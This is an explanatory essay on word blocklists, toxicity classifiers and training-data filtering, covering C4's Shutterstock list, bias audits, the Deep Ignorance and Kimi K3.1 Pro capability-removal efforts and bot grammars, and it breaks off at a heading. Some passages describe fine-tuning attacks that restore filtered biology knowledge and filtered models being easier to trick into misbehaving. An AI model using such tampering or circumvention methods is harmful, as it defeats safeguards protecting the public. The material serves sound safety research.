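AI companies now leave most of this work to classifiers, which score a text, and the operator chooses the score at which to block it. Because a classifier takes the whole text into account, it can in principle block a cruel sentence made of ordinary words and allow a harmless one about flights to Pakistan. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, cloud services through which other businesses use language models, offer ready-made classifiers for categories such as hate and violence, and also let customers add their own word lists. A list is still the surest way to exclude a particular word, and the customer can tell exactly why it blocked a text.

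Early classifiers made some of the same mistakes as blocklists. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored comments by how likely readers were to find them rude enough to leave a discussion. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* reports that it gave high scores to statements containing "black", "woman" or "deaf". Perspective had probably learned to associate these words with rudeness because many of the comments it was trained on insulted the people they describe. This is harder to fix than a blocklist error because there is no entry to delete.

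Reclaimed slurs are harder still. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes how the researchers Dorn and Kezar collected non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs, had gender-queer people annotate them, and tested five language models on the collection. The models did worst when queer people used the words about themselves in a positive or neutral way. In some cases they were right less than 24 per cent of the time.

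A coin toss would have been right about half the time. A blocklist containing the same slurs would have scored zero because it would have blocked every example, so the models were slightly better than wordfilter. Newer models may do better, but an overall accuracy figure could easily hide this weakness, just as a false positive rate of 0.5% could hide the fact that a filter blocks a country's name.

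thricedotted told Autostraddle in 2016 that researchers had hardly worked out how machines could infer the meaning of language, let alone how people use it in context. Language models have changed that. Veale showed ChatGPT several of the bots' posts, without saying where they came from, and asked whether they were offensive. It recognised the stereotype in the post about *Hamlet*, and rated the one with "redneck-red" at 6 or 7 out of 10. It also understood that a joke about an Irishman and potatoes was about the famine, and rated it 8 or 9. Veale, who said that he belonged to the joke's target group and found it amusing, disagreed with the score but respected the reasoning.

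He tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on a handful of texts, and asking whether a text is offensive encourages a model to find something wrong with it. He included no harmless posts for comparison, so the test couldn't measure false positives. But unlike Kazemi's list and Twitter's notice, the model gave a reason, which the maker of a blocked post can dispute, even though it may not accurately describe how the model arrived at its score.

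IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators of independent social networks, still includes Kazemi's list among its resources, and warns that word filters in any language can have unintended effects. IFTAS suggests that software could use such lists to restrict a text or to flag it for a person to review. A moderator who receives a flagged post about Pakistan can approve it in a second or two. This is practical on a small network, but a chatbot with millions of users can't make them wait for a moderator.

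## Blocking words in training data

A lab can also apply a word list much earlier, to the text a model learns from. Google researchers filtered a dataset called C4 this way, using a list that a stock-photo company had written for its search box.

### A list for search suggestions

Shutterstock sells pictures that people have labelled with keywords, and some of the keywords are rude. The company used *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to keep such words out of its search autocomplete and recommendations. The English list has about 400 entries, most of them sexual, and there are lists in 26 other languages, including Esperanto and Klingon.

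Shutterstock admitted that the choice of words was subjective and said it had asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Kazemi had asked what he would not say himself, which led to a different list. He blocked about 45 words that demean people, but wanted his bot to be able to mention porn. Shutterstock's list also contains slurs, but it adds "sex", "porn" and "nude", because the site shouldn't suggest nudes to a customer who has typed the first two letters of "nurse".

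Mistakes in the list did Shutterstock little harm. The list affected suggestions and recommendations, so a customer who wanted a blocked word could presumably still type it in full. Like Kazemi, the company put its list online for anyone to reuse and extend. Google used Shutterstock's list rather than Kazemi's, and there is no sign that wordfilter influenced the choice.

### One word removes the page

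C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google used to train language models such as T5. The raw material was a copy of the web from April 2019 by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, list the main rules for cleaning it:

- Drop any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark.
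- Drop any page that has fewer than five sentences or contains "Lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use.
- Drop any page that a language detector rates as less than 99 per cent likely to be English.
- Drop any page that contains a word on Shutterstock's list.

Under the last rule, a medical leaflet that uses the word "sex" once disappears completely.

Such a rule is more likely to remove a long harmless text than a short one. Suppose that one word in 100,000 in harmless texts matches the list. A text survives only if none of its words match, so its chance of surviving is 0.99999 raised to the power of its word count.

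| Innocent text | Words | Chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| A social media post | 20 | 0.02% |
| A web page | 500 | 0.5% |
| A book-length document | 50,000 | 39% |

The rule discarded little of the output of Kazemi's bots, whose posts had to fit into a tweet, but it would discard far too many books. In real texts, listed words cluster. An engineering manual might contain none of them and a novel several, so the true loss would be smaller for manuals and larger for novels.

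The size of C4 with and without the word list also shows the effect of page length. C4 has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly words) without the list, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed 7.6 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. Some of the long pages were no doubt pornographic, but a rule that removes a page for one word anywhere on it will usually remove long pages more often than short ones, whatever their subject.

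### Whose pages C4 lost

Dodge and colleagues used a program to group 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent of the pages fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list clearly removed much more than pornography, though some of the other pages may still have been hateful or otherwise harmful.

The researchers also estimated which kinds of English the list removed. They couldn't know who had written each page, so they used a statistical model of dialect that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets. The list removed 42 per cent of the pages that the model classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those it classed as White-aligned English and 7.2 per cent of the rest.

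The gap is very large, but the 42 per cent figure may be misleading. The list includes a spelling of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. A model of dialect built from tweets may well treat that word as a sign of African American English. If so, the same word would both place a page in that category and get it removed from the data, and the figure would exaggerate the loss for pages in the dialect that don't use the word.

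The list explains only part of the dialect's scarcity in C4. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the dataset. Adding back the 42 per cent of it that the list removed, along with the smaller losses from other text, gives a share of about 0.11 per cent before the list was applied. Most of the shortage must therefore have come from Common Crawl itself, from the other cleaning rules, or from a tweet-based model failing to recognise the dialect on web pages.

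Dodge and colleagues also searched for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the list was supposed to catch, but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage.

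They recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web, and warned that models trained on the filtered data would work poorly on text by and about minorities. The warning is plausible, but they measured only what was missing from the data and didn't train a model to test it.

### Seven filters compared

C4 was one dataset filtered with one word list, whereas *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven filters on the same text, so readers can tell which problems come from word lists and which come from filtering in general.

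The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. A program picked out people's names, matched them with Wikipedia pages, and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people that the researchers had built from Wikidata. On average, a sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin the database recorded. They divided these people into Western and "post-colonial", and counted minorities such as African Americans as post-colonial.

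Two of the filters were word lists from Shutterstock and a version of Hatebase, a collection of hate-speech terms. Three were classifiers for toxic language: Jigsaw's Perspective, an open-source package called profanity-check, and a FastText model used to build the open dataset Dolma. These five filters removed single sentences. The last two removed whole documents that looked too different from good writing. One used Wikipedia as its example of good writing, and the other used a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

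| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality (Reddit links) | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

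Overall, word lists and toxicity classifiers remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that this is always the case, but the Hatebase list removed mentions of post-colonial men at a slightly higher rate than mentions of Western women. For Perspective the difference is negligible. It removed 0.13 per cent of mentions of Western women, about 29 in a sample, and would have removed 24 at the men's rate. The difference is large for Shutterstock's list, FastText and profanity-check.

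Pornography is part of the explanation. Among the Western women in the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The researchers accept that removing such sentences isn't necessarily bad. But a filter against pornography therefore removes a larger share of the women than of the men, even if nobody intended this.

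Filtering changed the balance of the data less than one might expect from the percentages. Women made up 21.5 per cent of the mentions before filtering, and 21.2 per cent after every sentence that matched Shutterstock's list was removed. The imbalance already present on the web is much larger than what the filter added. However, the benchmark removed sentences, while C4 removed whole pages. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a follow-up audit from June 2026, gives an idea of the difference this makes.

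*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined 72,659 sentences, each from a different document, that at least one of four filters had flagged. It also sampled 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents, about three and a half for every flagged one, all of which would be lost under a rule that discards the whole page.

The choice of filter also determines which kind of harm a lab removes. The most frequent matches for Shutterstock's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Some of the "dick" matches probably referred to men called Dick, since every test sentence named somebody. The Hatebase matches included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to", which is hard to classify as hate speech. The classifiers also disagreed, and profanity-check flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that FastText flagged.

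The two quality filters could not replace filters for harm, because both were more likely to keep a harmful sentence than an average one. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 per cent of all sentences and roughly 90 per cent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based filter kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of the harmful ones.

In measuring who loses text, the benchmark counts only people with a Wikipedia page and misses anyone whom a text refers to by a pronoun, a nationality or the name of a group. Its results therefore can't confirm or refute what Dodge and colleagues found about dialects and sexual orientation.

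### What the list left in

A word list also misses harmful pages that use ordinary words. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to measure how many. They distinguished "toxic" pages, which promote harm (such as a guide to buying drugs online), from "topical" pages, which only discuss it (such as an article on drug policy). They wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni and had it label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer dataset.

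| Toxic pages, by type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% |

C4 has less than a quarter of Common Crawl's rate of toxic sexual pages, but nearly the same rate of pages that promote crime and a slightly higher rate of pages that promote hatred. This is about what one would expect from a list of mostly sexual words. C4's other rules also removed many shopping sites, which raised the share of everything else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list. FineWeb, at 3.9 per cent, was almost as toxic as Common Crawl.

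Mendu and colleagues object that keyword filters often remove topical pages, such as a medical article on preventing suicide. They found that topical pages made up 3.4 per cent of Common Crawl, 6.8 per cent of C4 and 10.6 per cent of FineWeb. Many therefore survived, but these figures don't show how many more there would have been without the blocklist.

They then trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate GPT-4's labels. It found 81 per cent of the toxic pages in a test set, and 88 per cent of the pages it flagged were toxic. It did much worse on hate and violence, where it found only 44 per cent, and its false positives were mostly news reports of hateful acts. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because GPT-4 also supplied the test labels, so HarmFormer gets credit for repeating GPT-4's mistakes. The team had also discarded most of the safe pages. Toxic pages are rarer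 on the real web, so more of the pages it flagged there would be safe.

To see how models behave after learning from such data, the team had six models continue the openings of 10,376 passages from the web. About 27 per cent of the continuations were toxic, as were 76 per cent of those that followed a toxic opening. These were base models, which hadn't yet been trained to be polite assistants. The team didn't train a model on cleaner data, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering would have helped.

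### Word lists as a first stage

Running a classifier on every page of the web is expensive, so some developers use a word list to decide which pages it should read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe such a pipeline. Their aim was to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help somebody make a weapon:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on risky biology and extracted key terms, such as "pathogen".
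2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It accepted any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 per cent of the main training data.
3. A classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether they really dealt with dangerous biology.
4. The program removed those that the classifier rated above a threshold.

The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model did. Without the word list, it would have had to read about twelve times as many documents and, if those were of similar length, would have used roughly 10 per cent as much computation as training. Requiring two matches also makes losing a long, innocent document less likely. In the earlier example, the chance of losing one of 50,000 words falls from 39 per cent to 9 per cent.

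But the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something, and they used the full pipeline on only some of the data. For both of their main filtered models, they filtered the first and largest part of the training data with the word list alone. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents, a slightly larger share than Shutterstock's list removed from C4. For the final stage of training, they again used only the list for one model, which removed 9.4 per cent of documents, and added the classifier for the other, which reduced the share removed to 5 per cent.

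The filtering worked well, though the models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about risky biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. This format matters because a model can beat chance on the usual multiple-choice version without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while random guessing scores 25.

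The more important test was whether the filtering would survive tampering, since anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtering held up through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the biology that had been filtered out. This attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so a lack of computing power wouldn't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the text would be harder. The collection they used, together with related test material, had cost its creators more than $200,000.

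Filtering training data, whatever the word list, cannot stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. A second technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences held when a model was given both extra training and a helpful passage.

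Other developers have written word lists for subjects far from those on Shutterstock's list. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether models behave worse after reading about AI that turns on people, and used a handmade list with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The list had to catch all 230 examples of such writing in a labelled set while removing less than 10 per cent of the training data. It also caught many pages on software, ecology and the military. If 1 per cent of the data concerned hostile AI and the list removed 10 per cent, nine out of ten removed pages would be about something else. That is acceptable in an experiment or as a first stage before a classifier, but it wastes data if the list makes the final decision.

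A dataset can also contain no blocked words and still teach a model something unwanted. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses lists of 7 to 45 strings to keep its training examples from naming the behaviour they are meant to produce. The list for drunk driving excludes "car", "road" and "beer". When such examples do produce the behaviour, a lab that searched them for the same words would find nothing.

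Classifiers have blind spots too, and these are hard to notice if the same classifier also selects the test material. *DETER* (2026), a study of removing medical knowledge from models, notes this risk in its own design. Any document its classifier misses stays in the training data and may also be missing from the test.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model whose weights it would let anyone download. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the release wouldn't advance what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the previous model, K3, 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says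 it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but left it far better at hacking than its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, suggests that this is because Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks, and breaking software draws largely on the ability to understand it. The timing probably mattered as well. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training, whereas K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi site, so it would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks.

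Moonshot defended releasing a model that could still solve four-fifths of the tasks. It argued that closed models already public for at least three months were better at them, and that defenders need such tools too, for example to check old code that nobody reviews. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check a comparison on a private test. Still, companies rarely publish results with and without a filter, and this makes the modest effect easier to believe, since a company making up a figure would probably have claimed a larger effect.

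### Whether models need harmful text

The case for filtering training data is strongest for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model can switch off an output filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. Its method removes single tokens instead of whole documents, so a long document with one bad passage should stay mostly intact.

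The main objection is that a model may need to be trained on harmful text to recognise it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at identifying it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams, one of which summed up its view as "Safety is not about censorship". Both teams filtered out toxic and harmful text and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones.

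O'Brien and colleagues suggest that each side is right about a different kind of content. Filtering works against precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, that appears in few documents and that a model can't easily infer. It works poorly against tendencies such as rudeness, because a model can assemble an insult from words it learned from harmless text. They call this speculation, but it fits the evidence. It would also explain Moonshot's result, since hacking seems to fall between the two, and a model can partly rebuild the missing knowledge from ordinary programming.

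If they are right, C4's word list targeted the kind of harm that filtering handles worst. With a hobbyist's word-chain bot, though, removing a slur from the source text did keep the bot from posting it.

Labs have options besides deleting a text or treating it like any other. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the makers of Meta's Llama 3 detected toxic text, left it in, and used the information at a later stage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes giving the public a model trained on filtered data and trusted users one trained on the full data. This would suit virologists, if someone can decide fairly who counts as trusted.

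Another objection is political. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, and notes that keyword filters are good at removing particular facts or historical events. A government could use the method that removes virology from training data to remove references to a massacre. The model would have no hidden knowledge of the massacre, because it would never have learned of it. Outsiders can best detect this if developers publish their lists, as Kazemi did. Dodge and colleagues could study C4 only because Google had published its rules and the list was public.

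Such openness has become rarer. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, and those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and seven other models or model families described no filtering of harmful training data. Others describe it in a sentence or two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that its developers removed sexual content and personal data, and that future filters will target individual harms. It includes no list of blocked words that readers could check for entries such as "Pakistan".

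## Choosing a bot's vocabulary and sources

A blocklist leaves a bot free to post anything its maker didn't think to forbid, including slurs. Some makers instead chose what a bot could say, by writing its word lists and sentence patterns themselves or giving it only texts they had read. Forgetting a word then matters less, because the bot just never uses it.

### Closed bots and green bots

Kazemi's distinction between closed and open bots simplified one that Mark Sample had drawn from Shakespeare criticism. Sample's *Closed Bots and Green Bots* (2014) borrowed the "closed world" of a castle under siege and the "green world" of the forest in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. A closed bot gets its material from within itself, whereas a green bot takes it from outside, most often from other people's tweets. Sample warned against treating "green" as a synonym for "open", because he also meant it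 to suggest a place where ordinary reason breaks down. Kazemi's "open" is enough for the narrower question of what a bot might post.

Sample classed template bots as closed, even if their vocabularies were vast, because they would eventually use up every combination. One example was Metaphor-a-Minute, whose fixed sentence pattern hadn't kept out the slur from Wordnik. A closed bot is therefore safe only if its material is, so somebody still has to read that material.

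### Writing a grammar

Tracery was a popular tool for writing closed bots. Compton, Kybartas and Mateas (2015) designed it partly for people who don't think of themselves as programmers. A Tracery grammar is a set of named lists, and an entry on one list can contain the name of another. The program picks a random entry from a starting list and replaces each list name in it with an entry from that list, repeating this until only ordinary words are left.

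Their example generates very short stories about pets. It has lists of five colours, four animals and five moods. A fourth list, for the pet, has three entries: "puppy", a mood followed by "kitty", and a mood followed by a colour and an animal. The last list has two openings, one of which is "Once there was a". With that opening and the third kind of pet, the program might produce "Once there was a pensive violet platypus".

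There is one puppy, five kitties and 100 other animals (5 × 5 × 4), which makes 106 pets and, with two openings, 212 stories. Anyone can read them all in about ten minutes. Reading a random sample is less reliable because the program chooses evenly among the three kinds of pet, so a third of the stories it generates are about a puppy and only one in 300 is about a pensive violet platypus. A maker who looked at 50 stories could easily miss a bad one.

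A list can also refer to itself. If the pet list included "[pet] with a [pet]", the program could write about a puppy with a puppy with a puppy, and only the length of a tweet would limit the number of possible stories.

Compton and colleagues point out that the program's only information about the world is the author's lists. It has no data on what colour real platypuses are or which combinations would upset somebody.

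### Kazemi's shared word lists

Kazemi had spent a year copying the same file of adjectives from one project to the next. In February 2014, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Corpora*, he started a public collection of similar lists. In *Corpora*, Kazemi asked contributors to keep each list to about 1,000 items. He ruled out complete dictionaries and suggested Wordnik to anyone who wanted every English noun. He hoped that a teacher with three hours for a class on Twitter bots could send students to the collection instead of having them spend the time cleaning up data.

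His reasons were practical, but the limit also helps with safety because a person can read 1,000 nouns in 15 minutes, though people may not have done so. Kazemi's guidelines for contributors cover file format, length and copyright, but not offensive words. A beginner who used the lists without reading them was trusting strangers' judgement, as Kazemi had trusted Wordnik's.

Emily Short, who writes interactive fiction, reported in *casual procgen text tools* (emshort.blog, 2016) that she spent much of the development time on a text generator selecting and revising its lists. At a workshop that year, Short and others imagined a tool that would tag every word so that an author could switch off offensive words, slang, or anything later than 1830. They weren't sure who or what would do the tagging.

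### How many sentences a person can read

Whether a maker can read everything a bot might post depends on multiplication. This table allows three seconds a sentence, without breaks.

| Generator | Possible outputs | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Three gaps, 20 words for each | 8,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Three gaps, 1,000 words for each | 1 billion | 95 years |
| 20 choices from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁹⁴ | – |

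Reading every possible output of the first bot would take its maker a day. The second bot, which uses three lists of the size Kazemi recommended, already has too many possible outputs to read. Sample's *House of Leaves of Grass*, a poem generator that appears on the site's page for *The Maze and the Other in Interactive Fiction*, has 100 trillion possible stanzas.

The last row is roughly a language model writing one sentence, with 50,000 choices at each of 20 steps, which gives about 10⁹⁴ possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish that a good model would hardly ever produce, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10³⁴ would be left. A smaller vocabulary doesn't help much. With 1,500 words, about as many as a small child knows, there are still more than 10⁶³ strings of 20 words. The small bots are readable mainly because they make so few choices.

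### Harmless words in a harmful sentence

The maker of the 8,000-sentence bot could save most of a day by reading its 60 words instead of all its sentences. This would catch a slur, but not words that are offensive only in combination.

*The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (Habitat Chronicles, 2007), written by a Disney consultant, recounts the company's 1996 plans for an online children's world in which nobody could harass anybody. Someone proposed letting children build sentences from a limited set of safe words. The project manager objected that a previous employer had tried this, spending weeks on menus of animals, cars and other innocent nouns. The first 14-year-old boy to test them had written "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny" within minutes.

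Unlike the boy, a bot that picks words at random isn't trying to be rude, but it posts so often that it can be rude by chance. Suppose one word in the first gap of the 8,000-sentence bot is rude when combined with one word in the second. The third gap can hold any of 20 words, so 20 sentences are bad, or one in 400. A bot that posts every hour would post one about every 17 days. The maker could look for such combinations by checking the 1,200 pairs of words from different gaps, which is much quicker than reading 8,000 sentences. That check wouldn't have caught the giraffe sentence, though, because no two words in it are rude together.

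Disney eventually gave up on single words in favor of complete sentences. In its online game Toontown, which used the system from 2002, new players could only pick sentences from a menu. Players could chat freely with friends after swapping a secret code, which they were supposed to do in person. Some instead invited each other to their virtual houses and arranged the furniture into the shape of each digit of the code, confirming each one with "Okay" from the menu.

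A random program can't plan a workaround like this, so allowing only complete approved sentences is a much stronger safeguard for a bot than for a chat room full of children. Toontown Rewritten, a revival of the game, lets players type, but only words from its dictionary. According to the Toontown Rewritten Wiki's *SpeedChat Plus*, it also has a blocklist, so its operators evidently don't consider the dictionary sufficient.

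### Vetting a source text

A maker can write every word of a small template bot, but a word-chain bot needs far more text than most people would want to write, so its maker has to take the text from somewhere else. The "You are what you eat" section of O'Leary's guidelines on mewo2 calls choosing and editing sources one of the hardest parts of making a bot. Makers often haven't read everything they feed to a bot, and have to decide how comfortable they are with the chance that the text contains something horrible.

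Parrish told Autostraddle that every dataset has "an emotional charge", whether it is Shakespeare's plays or live tweets, and that whoever builds something with it passes the charge on to the audience. If the maker doesn't reduce the charge, some of the audience have to cope with it themselves. The metaphor is vague, but it covers cases that a search for bad words would miss. A list of first names from a war memorial looks like any other list of names, but a joke bot could do harm with it.

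She didn't want makers to avoid such material altogether, only to take care with it and to be gracious when people pointed out mistakes. Some bots would have no content without it. Graham admired Caleb McDaniel's Every Three Minutes, which posted every three minutes to remind readers that somebody had been sold into slavery that often in the American South before the Civil War.

In the same discussion, thricedotted argued that no dataset is neutral and explained why the usual test of a model doesn't reveal this. They imagined a model trained on news in which 75 per cent of the people are men. Researchers test such a model on articles held back from the same collection, which are also mostly about men. The model therefore does well, and someone has to look at the source itself to find the skew. Rosenberg quotes thricedotted saying more bluntly, about Tay, that nobody should let an algorithm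 "mindlessly devour a whole bunch of data" without checking any of it.

Source text can contain private information as well as offensive content. *Our friends, the bots?* (Lloyd, 2016) describes a word-chain bot that learned from a private Slack group's chat history and joined in the group's conversation. The members loved it, and since they had written its source text, it revealed little they didn't already know. On Twitter, the same bot could have published fragments of their private lives. Lloyd suggested that makers ask whether a bot reveals secrets, and whose secrets they are.

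### The songbook bot that Higgins abandoned

Higgins meant to use sheet music for popular songs from around 1900, which the New York Public Library had digitised. Before he built anything, he found that some of the songs were racist. He told Motherboard that they had been acceptable in their day, but that he didn't want his bot to say such things.

Higgins could perhaps have kept the harmless songs. But the sheet music was scanned, so a word filter would have worked only after software had converted the images to text, and it could still have missed songs that mocked people without using a slur. Someone would have had to check each song, as Richardson did with the film reviews for @RealHumanPraise, but Richardson had a television programme waiting for the result, while Higgins had only an idea for a bot. Posting only the charming songs of 1900 would also have misled people into thinking that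 American popular music was much kinder than it was.

Vetting sources isn't always enough, either. Kazemi had good reason to trust professional news sites, but Two Headlines still produced the dress jokes by combining their headlines.

### Reciting *Huckleberry Finn*

O'Leary thought that the more a bot changes its source, the more of the responsibility its maker bears. O'Leary's example was Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a novel about a white boy and a man escaping slavery. The characters in it use the n-word constantly. A bot that recites the novel "can probably get away with" quoting the slurs, but they are harder to justify in a bot that assembles random sentences from the novel's vocabulary.

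This seems right, probably mainly because a quotation has an author. Readers can trace a recited sentence to a character in a particular scene, and to a writer whose purpose they can argue about. Nobody meant anything by the recombined sentence, which might put the slur into a cheerful remark about breakfast or, if the bot had a second source, next to the name of a living person.

Removing the word would also make the reciting bot misrepresent the book, whereas the recombining bot would lose only one word out of several thousand, and hardly any reader would notice. So the maker of the recombining bot has less reason to keep the word, as well as less excuse for using it.

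The reciting bot is harder to defend than O'Leary's example suggests, because on Twitter it would post one sentence at a time, and a follower who saw only one post could see the slur without the surrounding scene. The bot could reduce this problem by naming the book and chapter in every post.

A word chain falls between the two. If it chooses each word based only on the previous one, it mixes the text thoroughly, but if it uses the previous five, most sequences occur only once in the novel, so the bot copies long passages of Twain and occasionally jumps to another page. Readers couldn't tell where the quotation stopped.

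### Old books as training data

The material that put Higgins off now attracts developers of language models because its copyright has expired. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents a very large collection of openly licensed and public-domain text for training. A text's licence determines whether developers may use it, but checking licences does not filter out racist songs.

Arnett, Jones and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, explain that filters made for web pages suit such material badly. The language is old, and scanning software has misread many of the letters. (A slur with one wrong letter would get past a blocklist.) Their answer was Celadon, a classifier built for old text:

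1. People labelled a small set of passages.
2. The developers used these to refine the instructions for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta.
3. Llama then scored about 2 million passages from historical collections on five kinds of toxicity, each from 0 to 3.
4. The developers trained Celadon on 600,000 of these passages, half of them toxic.

Celadon processes 100,000 passages in five minutes, whereas Llama needed 3.4 hours. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about seven working weeks. The developers of *Common Corpus* used Celadon to filter the collection before releasing it, which Higgins didn't have the means to do. However, no person read most of what they removed or kept, and Celadon's accuracy is limited by how well Llama applied a few human examples.

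Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, made nearly the opposite choice. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, so that people could talk to something like a person of that time and researchers could test whether the model could work out later inventions. They warn that the model reflects the culture and values of its sources and can offend users.

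Higgins's bot would have shown the songs to people on Twitter, while talkie's users are looking for material from 1930, so a warning is more useful for talkie. But talkie writes new sentences in the style of its sources instead of reciting them, so by O'Leary's reasoning its makers can less easily blame the period for what it writes.

Talkie also shows how difficult it is to keep to even a simple rule about sources. Levine and colleagues wanted no text later than 31 December 1930, and trained a classifier to remove anachronisms. The model still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or an editor's later introduction to an old book. A rule against demeaning text would probably let more unwanted text through, because people agree less about what is demeaning than about dates.

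More modern influence entered when talkie's developers trained the model to hold a conversation. They began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to avoid modern manners, but then had one of Anthropic's Claude models grade talkie's answers and used another to generate practice conversations with it. An earlier, smaller version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles".

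### Stories that models write for models

If no suitable text exists, a developer can have a model write it. An early example is TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Eldan and Li (2023) created it to study how small a model could be and still write coherent English, not to improve safety.

TinyStories built its requests with something very like a Tracery grammar. For each story, a program drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words and inserted them into a fixed request for a short story in words that a three-year-old would understand. One request contained "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and also asked for a bad ending. In the resulting story, a girl decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down. The words were chosen at random because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 otherwise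 wrote much the same story again and again.

Eldan and Li gave two models the same opening, about two friends and a pot of soup. One model had 28 million parameters and was trained only on these stories. The other, GPT-2 XL, was more than 50 times as large and was trained on text from the web. In the small model's version, the soup is too bitter, so Tom apologises and makes a sandwich of sorts. In GPT-2 XL's version, Tom scowls that soup has to be "fresh like your daughter". The small model's story is clearly more suitable for young children, though this is only one pair, which the researchers picked as an illustration.

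Eldan and Li asked for simple words but didn't enforce this. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) puts the vocabulary of the finished stories at about 29,000 tokens. Many tokens are fragments or capitalised forms, so this doesn't mean 29,000 different words, but it is far more than 1,500. They did limit their own models to the 10,000 most common tokens, which still allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

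### Describing a source nobody has read

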